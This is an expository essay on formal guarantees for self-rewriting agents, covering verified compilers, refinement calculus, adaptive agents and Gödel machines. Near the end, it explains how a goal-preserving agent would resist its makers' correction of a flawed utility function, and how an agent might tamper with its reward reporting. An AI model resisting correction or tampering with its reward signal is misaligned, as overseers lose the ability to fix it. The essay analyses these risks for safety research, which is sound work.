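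Some of these assumptions can be proved. Myreen reports that Andreas Lööw designed a small processor called Silver and proved that its design, written in the hardware language Verilog, implements its instruction set. For CakeML programs on Silver, the proofs connect the program's specification to the Verilog design. Users still have to trust the formal definition of Verilog and the physical chip.

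### Compiling again and again

Chlipala uses induction to extend the guarantee to any number of self-compilations. Let *m*₀ be the bootstrapped executable, and let each later executable be the result of compiling *q* with the one before it:

*m*ₖ₊₁ = *m*ₖ(*q*).

Every *m*ₖ behaves as *q* does, by induction on *k*. The bootstrap proves this for *m*₀. If *m*ₖ behaves as *q* does, then *m*ₖ is a correct compiler, because *q* is one. Compiling *q* with *m*ₖ produces *m*ₖ₊₁, which therefore also behaves as *q* does.

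The executable *m*₀ computes the function compile, so when it compiles *q* with the same settings, it produces compile(*q*), which is *m*₀ again. Every later round produces the same file, bit for bit, so the compiler stays correct but does not improve. A second self-compilation is still a useful test, because a different file would mean that the processor, the operating system or something else in the trusted base had not behaved as the theorem assumes.

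A compiler can improve once in this way if a worse compiler built it. In Wheeler's test, T might produce slow code, so B₁ would be a slow executable of a good compiler. B₂ would then be a fast executable of the same compiler, and compiling the compiler's source with B₂ would produce B₂ again.

Chlipala hopes for a compiler that does a better job each time, which requires something to change between rounds. The change could come from a search with a time limit, since a faster executable can try more variants in an hour and may find a still faster version of itself. The output is no longer predictable, but the induction still works if the compiler is proved correct for every variant the search might choose.

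Another possibility is new source code, which requires a new proof. If someone writes a different compiler *r*, the old theorem shows that *m*ₖ(*r*) behaves as *r* does, but not that *r* is a correct compiler. CakeML's developers have improved it in this way. They rewrote almost the entire compiler for the second version, which Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend*. This version translates programs through 12 intermediate languages, with far more optimisation, and produces code for five types of processor. The team had to prove the new passes correct and then bootstrap the new compiler.

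According to the project's website, as of 2026 the CakeML compiler has eight intermediate languages and targets six architectures. Researchers have also used it, or parts of it, to build verified compilers for other languages, including PureCake for a Haskell-like language and Pancake for systems programming. In all this work, people design the improvements and prove them correct, and self-compilation then turns the result into an executable.

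### A theorem about k rounds

In the bootstrap, the proof assistant evaluates the compiler, so the resulting machine code is part of a theorem. In later rounds, the compiler runs on an ordinary computer, so the induction also tacitly assumes that each run goes as the model predicts.

CakeML's developers discussed repeated self-compilation on their mailing list in February 2017. In *Iterated bootstrap theorem?*, Tan (2017) asked whether they could prove a theorem about a "k-fold bootstrap", with one self-compilation inside the logic and k − 1 outside it. He thought that existing methods would probably suffice, but that the theorem would have "some weird nested assumptions" about each run.

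For two rounds, such a theorem would read roughly as follows. If the first executable is in memory and runs without exhausting it, and the operating system stores the output faithfully, then the stored file is a correct compiler. If that file is in memory and runs without exhausting it, its output is also correct. A third round would add another set of conditions inside the second. If a disk error damages the file in round two, the theorem guarantees nothing about later rounds. An agent that rewrites itself on real hardware would accumulate assumptions in the same way, unless something rechecked each successor independently.

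The developers mainly wanted to save time. Evaluating a large compiler inside a proof assistant is slow, so Tan suggested using a fast compiler with few optimisations there, then using the resulting program to compile the full compiler outside. Kumar replied that the idea would be worthwhile if it made bootstrapping substantially faster, but that translating the compiler into CakeML would take as long as before.

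In his first reply, Myreen proposed instead compiling a small CakeML interpreter inside the logic and running the bootstrap on that interpreter outside the logic. In a second message, he said the theorem would be that running one external program yields another that behaves as the verified compiler does. A second round might therefore save the developers work or produce more optimised code, but it would not strengthen the guarantee, because the theorem would have more assumptions and the same conclusion.

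### Code that changes while it runs

In the examples so far, each compiler finishes before anyone runs its output. A self-rewriting agent may have to change while it is running. Most methods for verifying machine code assume that the code in memory stays fixed. In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published a logic for certifying self-modifying code. It treats code as ordinary data in memory, so a proof can describe how an instruction changes before the processor reaches it.

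Verified just-in-time compilers are closer to an agent's case, because they generate new code from a program whose meaning is already fixed. The previous section described one that compares every new version with the original program. CakeML's first version also compiled at run time, which Myreen recalls as perhaps the hardest part of the work. The team borrowed proof methods from an earlier verification of a just-in-time compiler. The second version dropped this ability in favour of optimisation. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) presents Eval, the primitive that later restored it.

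A CakeML program can use Eval to construct, compile and run new CakeML code. The old and new code can call each other and share data. The developers wanted this mainly for Candle, a verified proof assistant whose users add their own code as they work.

The proof is the difficult part. When the program jumps to a new block of bytes, the proof has to relate those bytes to a source program and to a program in each intermediate language. Working backwards from machine code to source is impractical, and keeping every intermediate form in memory would be wasteful because the compiler has more than 30 passes.

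Sewell and colleagues therefore add an oracle to the formal semantics. The oracle is a list of all the programs that Eval will receive during the run, and it exists only in the proof. Whenever the running program executes new bytes, the semantics takes the next program from the list, compiles it, and checks that the result equals those bytes. If it does, the semantics gives the bytes the meaning of that program. The real machine never performs this check, because the proof shows that it always succeeds.

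The proof also relies on the invariant that the code in memory is a complete and valid program before each use of Eval and remains one afterwards, as though the compiler had produced the old and new code together. Eval places new code after the old and doesn't overwrite anything, so a program can grow this way but cannot replace its own compiler. The system also never recovers the space new code takes up, which could be a problem in a very long run.

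Eval works only on x86-64 processors under Linux. Running new code safely may require clearing old instructions from a cache and getting the operating system's permission to execute the memory that holds the code. The developers implemented these steps but did not verify them, because their model of memory includes neither caches nor permissions.

Compiling a CakeML program, whether in advance or at run time, can change its speed and size but not what it computes, even when the program is the compiler itself. If the warehouse robot compiled its controller a thousand times, it might respond to a person more quickly, but it would still choose the same command in each of its four situations. The robot would need a different controller to deliver more boxes by making better choices, and the compiler's correctness proof does not show whether that controller would be an improvement.

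## Which properties survive a long chain of rewrites?

A self-rewriting agent may need to change its decisions as well as its speed, such as by settling a choice that its makers left open. The refinement calculus, a theory of such changes, treats specifications and programs as the same kind of object, so a chain of rewrites can start from a loose description of acceptable behaviour and end in finished code. Each rewrite must be a refinement, meaning the new version meets every requirement the old one met. Correct compilation is a special case of refinement.

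Ralph-Johan Back invented the refinement calculus in his 1978 doctoral thesis. According to *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997), it attracted little interest until about 1987, when Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris began to publish on it. One of these early papers was Morris's *A theoretical basis for stepwise refinement and the programming calculus* (1987). Programmers already used stepwise refinement, turning a specification into code through many small changes, and the calculus gave them a way to prove each change correct.

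### When one program can replace another

The calculus rests on an idea of Edsger Dijkstra's, the weakest precondition. Let S be a program and *q* a condition on the state after it runs. Then wp(S, *q*) is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with *q* true. If S adds 1 to *x* and *q* is "*x* > 10", then wp(S, *q*) is "*x* > 9". Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, in *Refinement*, give rules for working it out from the text of a program, including these three:

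| Program | Weakest precondition for *q* |
|---|---|
| *x* := *e* (give *x* the value *e*) | *q*, with *e* in place of *x* |
| S, then T | wp(S, wp(T, *q*)) |
| S or T, an open choice | wp(S, *q*) and wp(T, *q*) |

An open choice is one the text does not settle. Anyone who relies on the program has to be ready for either outcome, so both alternatives must lead to *q*.

The warehouse robot's specification leaves one choice open. When the way is clear and the battery is fine, the specification is "*c* := go or *c* := charge", where *c* is the command the robot issues. In that situation, wp(specification, *c* ≠ stop) is true because neither alternative is to stop. But wp(specification, *c* = go) is false because the robot might charge.

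A program T refines S, in symbols S ⊑ T, if

wp(S, *q*) implies wp(T, *q*), for every *q*.

In *On the Refinement Calculus*, Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988) say informally that T refines S when T satisfies every specification that S satisfies. Both controllers that meet the robot's specification refine it, because anything guaranteed by "go or charge" is also guaranteed by "go" alone and by "charge" alone. Neither controller refines the other, because they give different commands when the way is clear and the battery is fine.

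### From one rewrite to a thousand

Refinement is transitive. If S ⊑ T and T ⊑ U, then for every *q*, wp(S, *q*) implies wp(T, *q*), which implies wp(U, *q*), so S ⊑ U. In a chain S₀ ⊑ S₁ ⊑ … ⊑ S₁₀₀₀, the last program therefore refines the first and is certain to achieve whatever the first was certain to achieve.

The same argument can be made with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The invariant is "the current program refines S₀". It is true at the start because every program refines itself, and it stays true after each refinement because the relation is transitive. The guarantee is as strong after a thousand rewrites as after one, provided every check was correct.

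A check that accepts small differences between one version and the next may not preserve a property over a long chain of rewrites. Suppose a robot uses a fair coin to break ties, and a checker accepts any new coin whose chance of heads is within 5 percentage points of the old one's. Ten accepted rewrites can then take the chance of heads from 50% to 100%. McIver and Morgan's *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems* instead puts the tolerance in the specification, which requires a coin "within 5% of being fair". If this means a chance of heads between 45% and 55%, no chain of refinements can leave that range.

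A large agent will probably rewrite one part at a time. Let F(P) be a whole program that contains the part P. Morgan and colleagues prove that if P ⊑ Q, then F(P) ⊑ F(Q), for programs made of sequences, conditionals and loops. When F(P) is the sequence "P, then R", the proof takes one line:

wp(P then R, *q*) = wp(P, wp(R, *q*)) ⇒ wp(Q, wp(R, *q*)) = wp(Q then R, *q*).

The middle step applies the definition of P ⊑ Q to the condition wp(R, *q*). This property, called monotonicity, lets the robot replace its route planner with a refinement while the proofs about everything else remain valid.

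Not every programming language is monotonic throughout. Cavalcanti and colleagues mention private attributes in object-oriented languages, because an improved component may lack the original's private attributes, and code that refers to them would then fail. A self-rewriting agent can also lose monotonicity if one part of it reads the source text of another. Rewriting the second part can then change what the whole agent does, even if the new text has the same meaning as the old one.

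### Reorganising the agent's memory

An agent that reorganises its mind may store what it knows in a completely different form. The standard method for proving such a change correct goes back to Hoare's *Proof of correctness of data representations* (1972). *Data Refinement Refined*, by He, Hoare and Sanders, describes the method's two parts. One is an invariant that the new representation must satisfy after initialisation and after every operation. The other is an abstraction function, which maps each new value to the old value it represents.

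Suppose the robot stores blocked aisles in a set *s*, and a new version stores them in a list *l*. The operations below follow de Roever's example in *Data Refinement*.

| Operation | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Start with aisle 5 | *s* = {5} | *l* = [5] |
| Record aisle 7 | *s* = {5, 7} | *l* = [5, 7] |
| Report a blocked aisle | 5 or 7 | 5, the first in the list |

The old version stores a set *s* and the new version stores a list *l*, neither of which is visible outside the program. The relation "*s* is the set of elements of *l*" holds at the start, and every operation preserves it. Any answer the list version gives is one the set version could have given, so the new version refines the old.

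He and colleagues allow the link to be any relation between old and new states. For each step of the new program, the prover shows that the old program could have taken a step to a matching state. Unlike the squares in CompCert's proof, this method proves inclusion even when the new program isn't deterministic.

However, matching forwards in time misses some correct changes. Suppose the old robot decides each morning whether to turn left or right at a junction, and stores the decision. The new version decides at the junction. Both robots may turn left or right, but the new robot's state in the morning matches neither stored decision, because it can still turn either way. He Jifeng and colleagues add a second kind of matching that works backwards from the end of a run, and prove that the two kinds together are enough for every correct change of representation.

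*Abstract interpretation as anti-refinement* (2013) points out that it doesn't matter which link the prover chooses, as long as every operation uses the same one. If the robot's navigation code starts to store distances in feet while its braking code still reads them as metres, the robot will brake too late.

Links also combine, so if one relation connects the first representation to the second and another connects the second to the third, following both connects the first to the third. After a thousand reorganisations, the agent's memory may look nothing like the original, yet a single relation still connects the two. The same applies to a stored goal. A successor could replace an explicit utility function with a table of commands that produces the same behaviour, and the proof would still succeed, though whether such a successor has the same values is a separate question.

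### Choices run out

Refinement cannot restore an option it has removed. Once the robot has replaced "go or charge" with "go", its program always commands it to go when the way is clear and the battery is fine. Every later refinement must do the same, even if the warehouse changes so that charging early would be wiser.

The number of such decisions is limited. A robot that may issue any of three commands in each of its four situations starts with 12 permitted combinations of situation and command. A refinement that changes what the robot may do must remove at least one combination and leave at least four, one for each situation. So in a chain of a thousand refinements, at most eight can change the robot's permitted behaviour. The other 992 or more can change only things like its speed, memory use and internal organisation.

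A specification can also become so strict that no real program can satisfy it. For example, "finish with *x* equal to both 0 and 1" refines every program in the calculus, because by definition it guarantees every condition. Morgan and colleagues call such specifications miracles. An agent that refines its specification before writing any code therefore needs a separate check that some program can still meet the specification.

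Back and von Wright treat programs as contracts. Refinement may add choices for the party who relies on the contract and remove choices from everyone else. Suppose a human operator relies on the robot and has two buttons, go and stop. A rewrite that removes the stop button is not a refinement, because the operator can no longer make the robot stop. Adding a charge button is a refinement, and so is adding a button that makes the robot go when a person is ahead, because the operator doesn't have to press it. Refinement preserves what the operator can achieve, including avoiding accidents, but it doesn't prevent the operator from causing one.

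### Outside the precondition

A specification often has a precondition, which states when it applies, and a postcondition, which states the required result. When the precondition is false, the program may do anything, including run forever.

Morgan and colleagues illustrate this with two programs that change a whole number *x*. The old program halves *x* if it is even and divides it by 3 if it is a multiple of 3. If both conditions hold, the program may do either. The new program halves *x* if it is even and otherwise divides it by 3, dropping any remainder.

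| Starting value of *x* | Result of old program | Result of new program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| 7 | anything, or no result | 2 |

The new program refines the old one. It picks one of the options the old program allowed at 6, and it adds a rule for 7, where none of the old program's rules applied.

A refinement can usefully define behavior that the original left open. In one of Cavalcanti and colleagues' examples, the operation of adding an element to a set is specified only for elements not already in the set. Their refinement also covers elements that are, leaving the set unchanged and returning the message "AlreadyMember". But a refinement that emptied the set in that case would be equally valid.

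This freedom is dangerous for an agent. Suppose the robot's specification assumes that its camera works. A rewrite that made the robot drive at full speed whenever the camera fails would still refine the specification, even if the present program always stops in that case. The makers can prevent this by requiring each successor to refine the present program, but that would also preserve any bad reaction the present program has. They can also extend the specification to camera failures, but they can cover only the failures they foresee.

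### When doing nothing is acceptable

Many rules for robots are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite moment, for instance when the robot moves while a person is ahead. A robot that never moves also never breaks that rule. If doing nothing satisfies every rule in a specification, then a program that does nothing is a valid refinement of it. The agent could therefore make itself useless in a single proved rewrite, and no later refinement of that program would make it work again.

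Under partial correctness, the postcondition has to hold only if the program finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies every specification. Total correctness, which wp expresses, also requires the program to finish, and de Roever writes it as partial correctness plus termination. Back and von Wright likewise count endless delay as a breach of contract.

A robot that should work indefinitely needs a liveness property instead of a termination requirement. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the robot eventually delivers every waiting box". The idle controller fails this requirement, but so does any robot whose path is blocked forever. The makers therefore also have to state an assumption about the surroundings, for example that every blockage eventually clears.

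Refinement preserves a liveness property if every run of the starting program has it and the formal model describes whole runs, including endless ones. The robot's specification doesn't guarantee progress, because a robot that may "go or charge" could charge every time. The makers have to add progress as a requirement before the chain begins, or at least before a rewrite makes the robot always charge.

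The word "eventually" sets no deadline, so a delivery after ten years would satisfy the requirement. If the makers require delivery within ten minutes, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a late robot violates it at a definite moment, when the ten minutes run out. A robot that does nothing would violate it too, so some safety properties can be satisfied only by acting.

### Chance and utility

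Conditions are either true or false, but a utility function gives numbers. McIver and Morgan, in *Abstraction and refinement in probabilistic systems*, describe a version of the calculus that works with numbers. In place of the condition *q* it has a function *f* that gives each final state a non-negative number, such as its utility. Then wp(S, *f*) is the greatest expected value of *f* that S guarantees from a given starting state. The rules for the two kinds of choice differ:

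- **Chance.** If S runs with probability *p* and T runs otherwise, the value is *p* · wp(S, *f*) + (1 − *p*) · wp(T, *f*).
- **Open choice.** If either S or T may run and nobody knows how likely each is, the value is the smaller of wp(S, *f*) and wp(T, *f*).

T refines S if wp(S, *f*) ≤ wp(T, *f*) for every function *f* and every starting state. A condition is the special case in which *f* is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. McIver and Morgan call these functions "expectations". Programs are expectation transformers because they turn an expectation on final states into one on starting states.

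Suppose a robot is sent to deliver a box. Delivery has utility 10 and failure has utility 0. Route A succeeds with probability 0.5, route B with 0.7 and route C with 0.9, so their expected utilities are 5, 7 and 9. The robot's first program allows any of the three routes. One rewrite excludes A, and the next makes the program choose between B and C by a fair coin toss. The last column of the table uses the opposite utility function, which gives 0 to delivery and 10 to failure.

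| Program | Guaranteed expected utility | Guaranteed value for the opposite utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | min(5, 7, 9) = 5 | min(5, 3, 1) = 1 |
| B or C | min(7, 9) = 7 | min(3, 1) = 1 |
| Fair coin between B and C | ½ · 7 + ½ · 9 = 8 | ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2 |

Neither column ever falls, because the definition of refinement covers every *f*. The guarantee therefore covers the makers' utility function even if nobody has written it down, so long as that function depends only on the outcomes in the model. The guarantee also requires the modelled probabilities to be right. If route B actually succeeds only 40% of the time, the second program may deliver an expected utility of 4 instead of 7.

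Because refinement covers every *f*, it also rules out an obvious improvement. Always taking route C would raise the robot's expected utility from 8 to 9, but it doesn't refine the coin toss because it would lower the opposite value from 2 to 1. In general, if a program always finishes and contains chance but no open choices, every refinement of it behaves exactly as it does. McIver and Morgan note in their book that earlier logics of probabilistic programs replaced open choice with chance, and so lost refinement as a way to get from a specification to code.

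The order of rewrites therefore matters. The robot could have gone straight from "B or C" to C, which is a refinement and guarantees 9. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) describes how to make such decisions automatically. Given a program with open choices and a particular *f*, the method narrows the conditions under which each alternative may run, so that only those with the best expected value remain. Where several are equally good, it can leave the choice open. Unlike a proof of refinement, this method requires the utility function.

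### Five kinds of property

Back and von Wright's theory does not cover efficiency, so small losses of efficiency can build up even when every rewrite is a correct refinement. If each rewrite increased the robot's memory use by 1%, the thousandth successor would need about 21,000 times as much memory as the original.

In *Will Informatics be able to Justify the Construction*, Goerigk and Langmaack (2001) define relative correctness for compilers, which separates errors users can accept from errors an implementation has to avoid. If an agent's makers count running out of memory as an acceptable error, the resulting guarantee has the same loophole as CakeML's theorem.

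Makers who care about time or memory can include it in the modelled state. Expectation transformers can express quantities such as the expected time until some event, according to *An expectation transformer approach to predicate abstraction and data independence* (2010). The specification should then set a limit, such as "at most five seconds", rather than an exact time, because a faster program would not refine a starting program that was certain to take exactly five seconds.

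The table shows which kinds of property survive a chain of refinements of any length. In every case, the starting program must have the property.

| Kind of property | Example for the robot | Does refinement preserve it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | It never moves when a person is ahead | Yes | The precondition covers the situation |
| Liveness | It eventually delivers every waiting box | Yes | The model describes endless runs, and assumptions about the surroundings hold |
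| Expected value | Its guaranteed expected utility is at least 7 | Yes | Utility is non-negative and depends only on modelled outcomes, and the modelled probabilities are right |
| Resource use | It responds within a second | Not in general | The model must include time or memory, and the specification must limit it |
| Secrecy | Its movements don't reveal what a customer ordered | Not in general | Each proof must also compare possible runs with one another, because a rewrite may settle an open choice in a way that depends on the secret |

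## Can a rewrite improve the agent and still keep its goals?

A checker that requires identical behaviour never lets an agent make better decisions, and refinement changes behaviour mostly by removing options. For an agent to learn from experience or use new equipment, its checker must require a different kind of proof.

### Four things to prove about a successor

Suppose the warehouse robot gets a better sensor. Plastic curtains hang between some aisles, and the robot can safely push through them. Its old sensor can't tell a curtain from a person, so its controller stops at both, and a worker has to hold the curtain aside. The specification requires the robot to stop for a person and to go when the aisle is open, but allows it to do either at a curtain. The new sensor can tell curtains and people apart, and a new controller uses it to drive through the curtains.

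| Required proof | What it permits | What it doesn't guarantee | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same behaviour:** the successor does exactly what its predecessor did | Changes in speed, memory use and internal organisation | Anything outside the model | Rejected |
| **Refinement:** the successor meets every requirement its predecessor met | Settling choices that the predecessor left open | That those choices stay open | Rejected |
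| **Same specification:** the successor meets one fixed specification | Any decision within the specification, including reversing an earlier one | Anything the predecessor did well beyond the specification | Accepted if the model assumes a perfect sensor |
| **Higher expected utility:** the successor does better on average by the present utility function | Any change whose expected gains exceed its expected losses | Any rule that the utility function doesn't make absolute | Accepted if the gains outweigh the risk |

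The new controller fails the refinement check because the old sensor couldn't tell curtains from people. The specification allows the robot to stop or go at a curtain, but the old program had to treat curtains and people alike, so it always stops at both. Every refinement of that program must do the same. A checker that compares the successor with the specification would accept the new controller, but it would also accept a later rewrite that went back to stopping at every curtain.

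The utility test depends on numbers. Suppose that out of 1,000 obstacles the old sensor reports, 900 are curtains and 100 are people. Driving through a curtain is worth 1 unit of utility more than stopping, and hitting a person costs 10,000. The new sensor mistakes a person for a curtain once in 2,000 times. Over 1,000 obstacles, the new controller gains

900 · 1 − 100 · (1/2,000) · 10,000 = 900 − 500 = 400.

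It passes the test, although it will hit a person about once in 20,000 obstacles. Someone could prove that it meets the specification only by assuming that the sensor is perfect, while knowing that it isn't.

If the predecessor meets the specification, each of the first three proofs implies the next. Same behaviour implies refinement, and refinement implies that the successor meets the same specification. Higher expected utility is the most permissive test in some respects, but meeting the same specification doesn't imply it. The idle robot meets its specification but has low utility. The robot with the new sensor has higher utility, although it sometimes breaks its specification.

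### Which changes need no new check?

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) used the same-specification test and studied how to make it fast enough for agents that adapt while they work. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon considered this law too general to implement directly and suggested replacing it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file."

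The main example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples and hands them to the other, which takes them to the lander. Each machine has a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton, which consists of a set of states, the actions the machine may take in each, and the conditions under which it moves from one state to another. A plan has a property if every sequence of actions it allows has that property. Gordon studied two types:

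- **Invariance:** some event never happens. For example, the second rover never delivers samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth.
- **Response:** one event always leads to another. For example, if the first rover delivers samples, the lander eventually receives some.

An evolutionary algorithm makes small random changes to the plans and keeps those that score well. After a change, a model checker normally has to search all the reachable states to confirm that the properties still hold. Gordon proved that some kinds of change don't require this search.

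| Change to a single plan | Invariance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, narrow its condition, or remove an action | Always preserved | Always preserved |
| Redirect an action so that the agent stays where it is, or moves to a state it could already reach in one step | Always preserved | Not always |
| Add a transition, widen its condition, or add an action | Not always | Not always |

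Deletion only shrinks the set of sequences that the plan allows, so it preserves every property, just as CompCert's inclusion theorem shows that compilation preserves every specification. But too many deletions can leave a plan that allows no sequences, which trivially has every property, so the agent must check separately that its plan is still usable.

Redirecting an action never makes a new action possible, so an event that could never happen before still can't. But redirection can create an endless loop. Suppose action *a* always takes the agent to a state where it does *d*. If a rewrite keeps the agent in the same state after *a*, the agent can repeat *a* forever and never do *d*.

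With several agents, redirection can break invariance too. In the rover example, the lander switches from transmitting to receiving when the second rover picks up samples. If a rewrite makes the lander stay in its transmitting state instead, the lander does nothing that it couldn't do before, but the second rover still moves on to delivering and can now deliver while the lander transmits. Deletions remain safe with any number of agents.

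Gordon devised partial checks for the other changes. One check, for changes that widen the condition on a transition, examines only that transition. For a response property, it rejects any new action that would itself require a response. If the old actions on the transition were responses, other parts of the plan may depend on them, so the new actions must also be responses.

In experiments with three agents, whose joint plan had 91,125 states, this test took about six millionths of a second. A complete check took about 48 minutes, roughly half a billion times as long, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the complete check also traced thousands of violations. Half of the quick test's predictions were wrong, but every error was the rejection of a safe change, which matters little to an agent that can immediately try another. A more thorough partial check works for any change and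 finds every new violation. It was about 8 times faster than a complete check for response properties and more than 200 times faster for invariance.

The evolutionary algorithm's score, not any of these checks, indicates whether a new plan is better. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) describes a related approach that tests changes in simulation instead of proving them safe. Each controller manages stock using a finite list of rules, and when it fails, the procedure makes a predefined edit, such as adding or deleting a rule. Some repairs fixed part of a problem but broke another limit, and the procedure rejected them.

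### A machine that waits for a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that must prove a rewrite worthwhile before making it. The program has a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and whatever its makers know about its surroundings. The searcher can add only axioms and valid inferences to a proof.

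For each candidate rewrite, the searcher tries to prove a target theorem:

*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present program and continue searching).

Here *u* is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life, taking into account the time it spends searching. Once the machine finds a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The next section covers whether the machine has good reason to trust a new proof searcher.

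The right-hand side of the theorem prevents the machine from accepting the first small improvement it finds. Suppose a rewrite has an expected utility of 105 and the present program, if never changed, has 100. If the machine keeps searching, it will probably find something much better, so continuing has an expected utility of 115. The theorem is then false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. If continuing had an expected utility of only 103, the theorem would be true and the machine could switch as soon as it found a proof.

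Schmidhuber therefore calls each switch "globally optimal", meaning that switching is better than waiting for whatever the present searcher would find later. A better program may still exist that the searcher would never find. The result assumes consistent axioms, but the axioms also need to be true. A robot with consistent but false axioms about its sensor could prove that a dangerous rewrite was an improvement.

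Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to its current utility function. It may change almost anything else. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a task rewards repeating one action as fast as possible, and the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It would still pursue its original goal, but it could no longer improve itself.

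The 2006 revision of the proposal left open how to build a practical version, and in particular which theorems to supply so that the machine needn't prove everything from scratch. Starting from scratch would be extremely slow because the searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and the share of time each program gets depends on its length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets one part in 10³⁰ of the time. If that program needs a thousand steps to write its proof, the search takes about 10³³ steps. At a billion steps a second, that is more than a million times the age of the universe. The initial searcher is "optimal" only in a sense that ignores constant factors like this one.

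A better theorem prover would shorten the search, but someone would still have to supply the axioms about the world. To accept the new curtain controller, the machine would need axioms that imply how often the sensor mistakes people for curtains. Schmidhuber notes that axioms can describe probabilities and that proofs can be about expected results. He also argues that if no proof of an improvement exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That argument is less convincing, because engineers often adopt improvements based on tests. His earlier success-story algorithm also relied on tests, and it undid changes that were not followed by faster growth in reward. Later self-improving systems have also used tests instead of proofs.

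### When an agent has a reason to change its goal

Omohundro argued that an agent will protect its utility function because it judges every rewrite by that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument and proves that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In the paper's model, each action affects the world and also sets the agent's policy or utility function for the next step.

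Their example is a chess-playing agent that gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens. Suppose its current play earns an average utility of 0.5 a step, while a successor with no interest in chess would earn 0.1 by the original utility function. The agent gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step before, so a steady utility of *x* a step adds up to *x*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*x*. The totals in the table start from the step after the change.

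| Agent | Which utility function does it use to judge the future? | Whose actions does it predict? | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its successor's | Either its own or its successor's | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its own, as if nothing had changed | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its successor's | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it types the command, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it foresees that its successor would play badly and counts this as a loss.

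Everitt and colleagues prove the realistic case by induction. An agent that acts optimally by its first utility function won't choose a successor that acts worse by that function. The successor therefore also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor. Bill Hibbard's earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they gain by it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. The Gödel machine's target theorem uses the realistic way of valuing successors.

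The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The first policy is exactly optimal, which is beyond any agent in a complicated world.
- The agent knows what each self-modification will do. This rules out the mistakes that a proof is supposed to catch.
- The agent's surroundings respond to what it does in the world and not to its code. An opponent who can read the code breaks this assumption, as in Omohundro's example of an agent that adopts a taste for revenge.
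- Nobody else changes the agent.

Even under these assumptions, the chess agent may tamper with the program that reports its wins, because doing so changes its input and not its utility function. A successor may also have a bad policy for situations that the agent never reaches.

A realistic agent protects any mistakes its makers made in its utility function. Suppose the warehouse robot's makers decide that hitting a person should cost a million units instead of 10,000. With the corrected function, the robot would stop at curtains again. Its current function counts that as a loss of 400 units per 1,000 obstacles, so the robot has a reason to resist the correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that an agent designed to learn its utility function gradually may have a reason to stop learning.

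For an agent that learns what people want, "keeping the goal" could mean keeping its current estimate or keeping the process that improves the estimate. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) treats a mismatch between a utility function and its definition as a separate problem, and aims to preserve the design intention. Because ethical properties are hard to prove, he also proposes estimating and minimizing the probability of failure.

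### Skills from other agents

An agent can also improve by copying a skill from another agent. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* takes its example from a film whose hero learns kung fu by having it loaded into his brain. Software agents could exchange skills as modules in a similar way. Chlipala divides the receiver's work between a "Skeptic", which decides whether to accept a module, and an "Archivist", which fits it into what the agent already has.

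A digital signature can show who sent a module, but the sender may be hostile, hacked or mistaken. A new maintainer of a popular JavaScript package once added a flaw that took effect only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. Chlipala therefore wants the Skeptic to use proof-carrying code.

The protection depends on what the proof establishes. Suppose the warehouse robot receives a module for recognising curtains. A proof of isolation could show that the module uses only the memory the robot gives it, but the module might still mistake people for curtains. A proof of functional correctness could show that it gives the right answer for every image, but someone would first have to define mathematically which images show a person. Chlipala also discusses proofs that a module doesn't leak secrets, for example through its timing.

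Writing specifications is also difficult for ordinary users. *Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford) proposes that a language model's provider send a safety proof with the code the model writes. Software would work out the safety conditions, so users wouldn't have to write formal logic. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from code to an AI system's answers.

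*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* suggests another way to leave room for improvement. The makers define a menu of acceptable functions, all of them safe, and the system chooses one. In Chlipala's words, it "gets to surprise us exactly once". If the choice is final, people can rely on the chosen function, but a robot that chose to stop at curtains could never benefit from its new sensor. If the robot may choose again at each rewrite, it can use the sensor, but people can rely only on the properties shared by every function on the menu.

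### Combining limits with improvement

These approaches differ in what they treat as the goal and in how they judge whether a change is an improvement.

| Approach | Required proof | What stays fixed | Who or what judges improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-compiling compiler | Same behaviour, or refinement where the source leaves choices open | What the program may do | Measurements of speed and memory use |
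| Gordon's adaptive agents | Same specification | A list of properties | The evolutionary algorithm's score |
| Gödel machine | Higher expected utility | The utility function, unless changing it scores better by that function | The proof itself |
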